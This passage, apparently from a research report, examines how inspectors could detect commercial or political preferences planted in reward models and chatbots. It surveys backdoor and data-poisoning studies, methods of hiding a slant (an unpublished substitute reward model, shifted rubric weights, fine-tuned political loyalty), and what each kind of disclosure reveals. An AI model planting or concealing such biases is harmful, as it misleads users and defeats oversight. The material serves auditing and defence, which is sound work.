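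That figure applies to an inspector who averages over all prompts. Sorting the prompts into 100 topics and testing each name in each topic gives 100,000 tests, which raises z₁ to 4.89. Each test then needs about 610 pairs, or 61,000 for each name, about 70 times fewer than before. This works only if one of the topics matches the condition, as it did for the triple spaces in Wang's search. If the condition is a phrase that could appear in any topic, sorting doesn't help.

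The size of the preference matters too. If it is five standard deviations where it applies, a single affected pair will stand out. If it applies to 1% of prompts, an inspector who tests 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one affected prompt, and can look for it by reading the pairs with the largest score differences. A preference that is both rare and weak is harder to detect.

A preference that affects only 1% of prompts could still be valuable to a client, because those prompts could include every question about which medicine to take. The inspector therefore has reason to begin with questions where money is at stake. A planted preference also tends to spill over to prompts similar to those it targets, as the one about dates did in the study by Fu and colleagues. A developer could help by publishing the prompts it used for reinforcement learning, so that the inspector could test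 the reward model on them.

The same search takes far more computation for a policy. Lamerton and Roger suggest comparing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, with perhaps 20 automated conversations for each combination. For 1,000 names and 100 conditions, that is 2 million conversations. They call such a search prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities.

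Cryptographic results limit every kind of inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard assumptions that no efficient test can find some planted behaviours. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result to a class of deep networks. Neither paper deals with reward models, but the theorems mean that nobody can certify an arbitrary network as free of hidden behaviour.

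Proofs that backdoors can be undetectable are much less relevant to commercial favouritism. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an undetectable behaviour has to be vanishingly rare on ordinary inputs, or testing on those inputs would reveal it. A client who wants better publicity needs the preference to affect questions people really ask, so ordinary testing could detect it.

### Whether the published reward model did the training

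So far the inspector has been testing the reward model that the developer chose to publish. A developer with something to hide could train its policy against a different one.

Rerunning the training would, in principle, show whether a reward model was built to serve its maker or a client. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the settings, the random seed and the sequence of data determine a network's final weights almost completely. But it also calls a full rerun unworkable, because developers won't hand over their data and weights and because the rerun would cost as much as the original. The cost objection is weaker for reward models, which are often small, but secrecy remains a problem.

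Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for evidence that takes fewer resources to obtain. They define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. In one method, the developer commits to a random seed before training. In another, the verifier checks whether an example was used in training by relying on networks' tendency to overfit temporarily to examples they have recently seen. Their procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) pursues a similar goal with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

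To be useful here, a proof would have to cover both the step from the preference data to the reward model and the step from the reward model to the policy. Even then, it would not show that the data was fair.

An outsider who has the policy from before and after reinforcement learning can roughly check the published scores without the developer's help by comparing them with the implicit reward calculated from the two policies' probabilities. The outsider can estimate β from ordinary answers and then check answers that mention the client.

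Suppose β is 1 and the published reward model scores a favourable answer only 0.1 points above its neutral twin. If training tripled the odds of the favourable answer relative to the twin, the policy formula implies a gap of 1.1 points, because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. Something other than the published model must account for the remaining 1 point. This would give the inspector a specific question to put to the developer, but it wouldn't prove a substitution, since real training only approximates the formula and developers use other training signals.

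Some researchers try to reconstruct the reward using only the language model trained on it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats that model's answers as expert demonstrations and searches for a reward that would explain them. *IR³* (2026) builds the recovered reward as a separate network and looks inside it for features that correspond to cheating. An inspector could compare either reconstruction with the published reward model, but a mismatch would only be a clue, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

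### Rubrics, judges and later fine-tuning

Many developers now also train against rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric can be easier to inspect than a reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in its experiments. Its reward is a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria, with weights estimated from a language model's rankings of answers. For Google's Gemma, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. An inspector could see that in the list of weights without running any test.

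It is also easy to hide a slant in the weights, because someone who reads only the criteria won't notice it. The researchers raised the weight on arguing for conservative positions, lowered the weight on arguing for liberal ones by the same amount, and trained three language models on the answers that the new reward preferred. All three shifted in the intended direction, even on political topics left out of the training. The range of positions they could reach was about as wide as the range among existing chatbots.

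A rubric can, however, keep out some biases. Gaebler's group altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policy, while rubric-based ones passed on very little. Their rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender but no way to express which gender should benefit. A criterion for treating companies unequally should work the same way.

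This protection depends on the language model that applies the criteria, which may have preferences of its own. Parikh's study suggests that a judge's preferences can spread without a visible trace in the data. GPT-4o rated the answers in Ai2's Tülu 3 data, and where its preferred brand differed from that of Tülu's base model, preference training moved Tülu toward GPT-4o's choice by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so the comparison is approximate.

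A model can also acquire a slant after training with a reward model, or without one. Lamerton and Roger planted their political loyalty by fine-tuning on example conversations, so no reward model contained it. Later training doesn't necessarily remove a preference either. Talaei and colleagues took a model with a planted fondness for owls and trained it on mathematics. When asked about its favourite animal, it still named owls 92% of the time, down from 94%.

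### Whether the preference reaches the policy

Finding a slant in a reward model doesn't show that users will encounter it. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) measured how much of a planted preference carries over into a trained model, while developing a way to check whether a company trains on its users' private documents. An auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and, when the marker is present, gives better ratings to answers that contain an odd string of characters. If the company trains on these documents and ratings, its model should become slightly more likely to produce the string after seeing the marker.

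With the marker in 1% of the examples, the reward models learned to score the string about half a point higher when the marker was present. In the policies, the marker raised the logarithm of the string's probability by only 0.08 on one dataset and 0.12 on the other, making the string 8% to 13% more likely. The researchers conclude that 17–23% of the signal survived and call reinforcement learning a "lossy" channel.

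The percentage depends on β. Under the policy formula, a score gap of half a point shifts the logarithm by β times half a point, so a β near 0.2 should give a survival rate of roughly 20%. A developer that allowed more movement away from the base model would pass on more of the preference.

The auditors could detect even the faint signal. On one dataset, their method caught 67% of the policies trained on the documents, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the others. They needed token probabilities and many queries, and they knew exactly which string to look for.

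The starting policy also matters. In Baumgärtner's experiments, every policy that already produced the planted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers learned the preference. The training method helps explain this, because the reward model selects from 32 answers to each prompt. The chance that at least one of them mentions the client is about 82% for a policy that does so 5.3% of the time, but only 15% for one that does so 0.5% of the time.

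An inspector who looks only at the reward model may therefore flag a preference that no user will see. Having access to the policy too also covers the case that Hahm and colleagues demonstrated, in which the reward model itself seems to have no hidden preference.

### What each disclosure could reveal

Preference data is more useful for inspection when the slant is conspicuous. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying samples of their training conversations were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was planted. But encouragement of political violence is easier to recognise than favourable remarks about a soft drink. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their altered answers hard to detect because they closely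 resemble the originals.

The table compares what an inspector could learn from five kinds of disclosure. The last column covers slants that came from the policy's own habits or from later fine-tuning.

| Disclosure | Always favours a party the inspector suspects | Always favours an unknown party | Favours a party only on some unknown prompts | Slant from outside the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
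| Written description | No, but it can contain a promise to test against, as OpenAI's Model Spec did on flattery | No. Skywork's report warned only that a reward model may favour "certain response types" | No, for the same reason | Not by itself, but a promise about the finished chatbot applies whatever caused the breach |
| Preference data | Often, by counting how often the name wins. Not if the preference came from the judge, as Parikh suspects for brands | Sometimes. Automatic summaries can drop patterns that affect few pairs | Rarely. Averages over all prompts hide it, though a monitor may catch blatant examples | No. The data for later stages would be needed |
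| Reward model | Yes, but a planted preference may look like an ordinary one | Yes, with about 430 pairs for each name, along with many innocent preferences | If it is strong or matches a topic, like the triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found | No. Hahm's published reward models passed the counterfactual test |
| Reward model and a clean comparison | Yes, unless the comparison model shares the slant | Yes, if the name is on the list, with up to twice as many pairs | No easier to find, but easier to judge once found | No |
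| Policy before and after training | Yes, if training passed the preference on. Chen and colleagues found that only about a fifth survived | Often. Talaei and colleagues exposed a planted soft drink in every session with one auditor | Sometimes. Comparison with the base model can help, while conversation alone failed for Lamerton and Roger | Yes, if the release includes the policy from before the slant entered |
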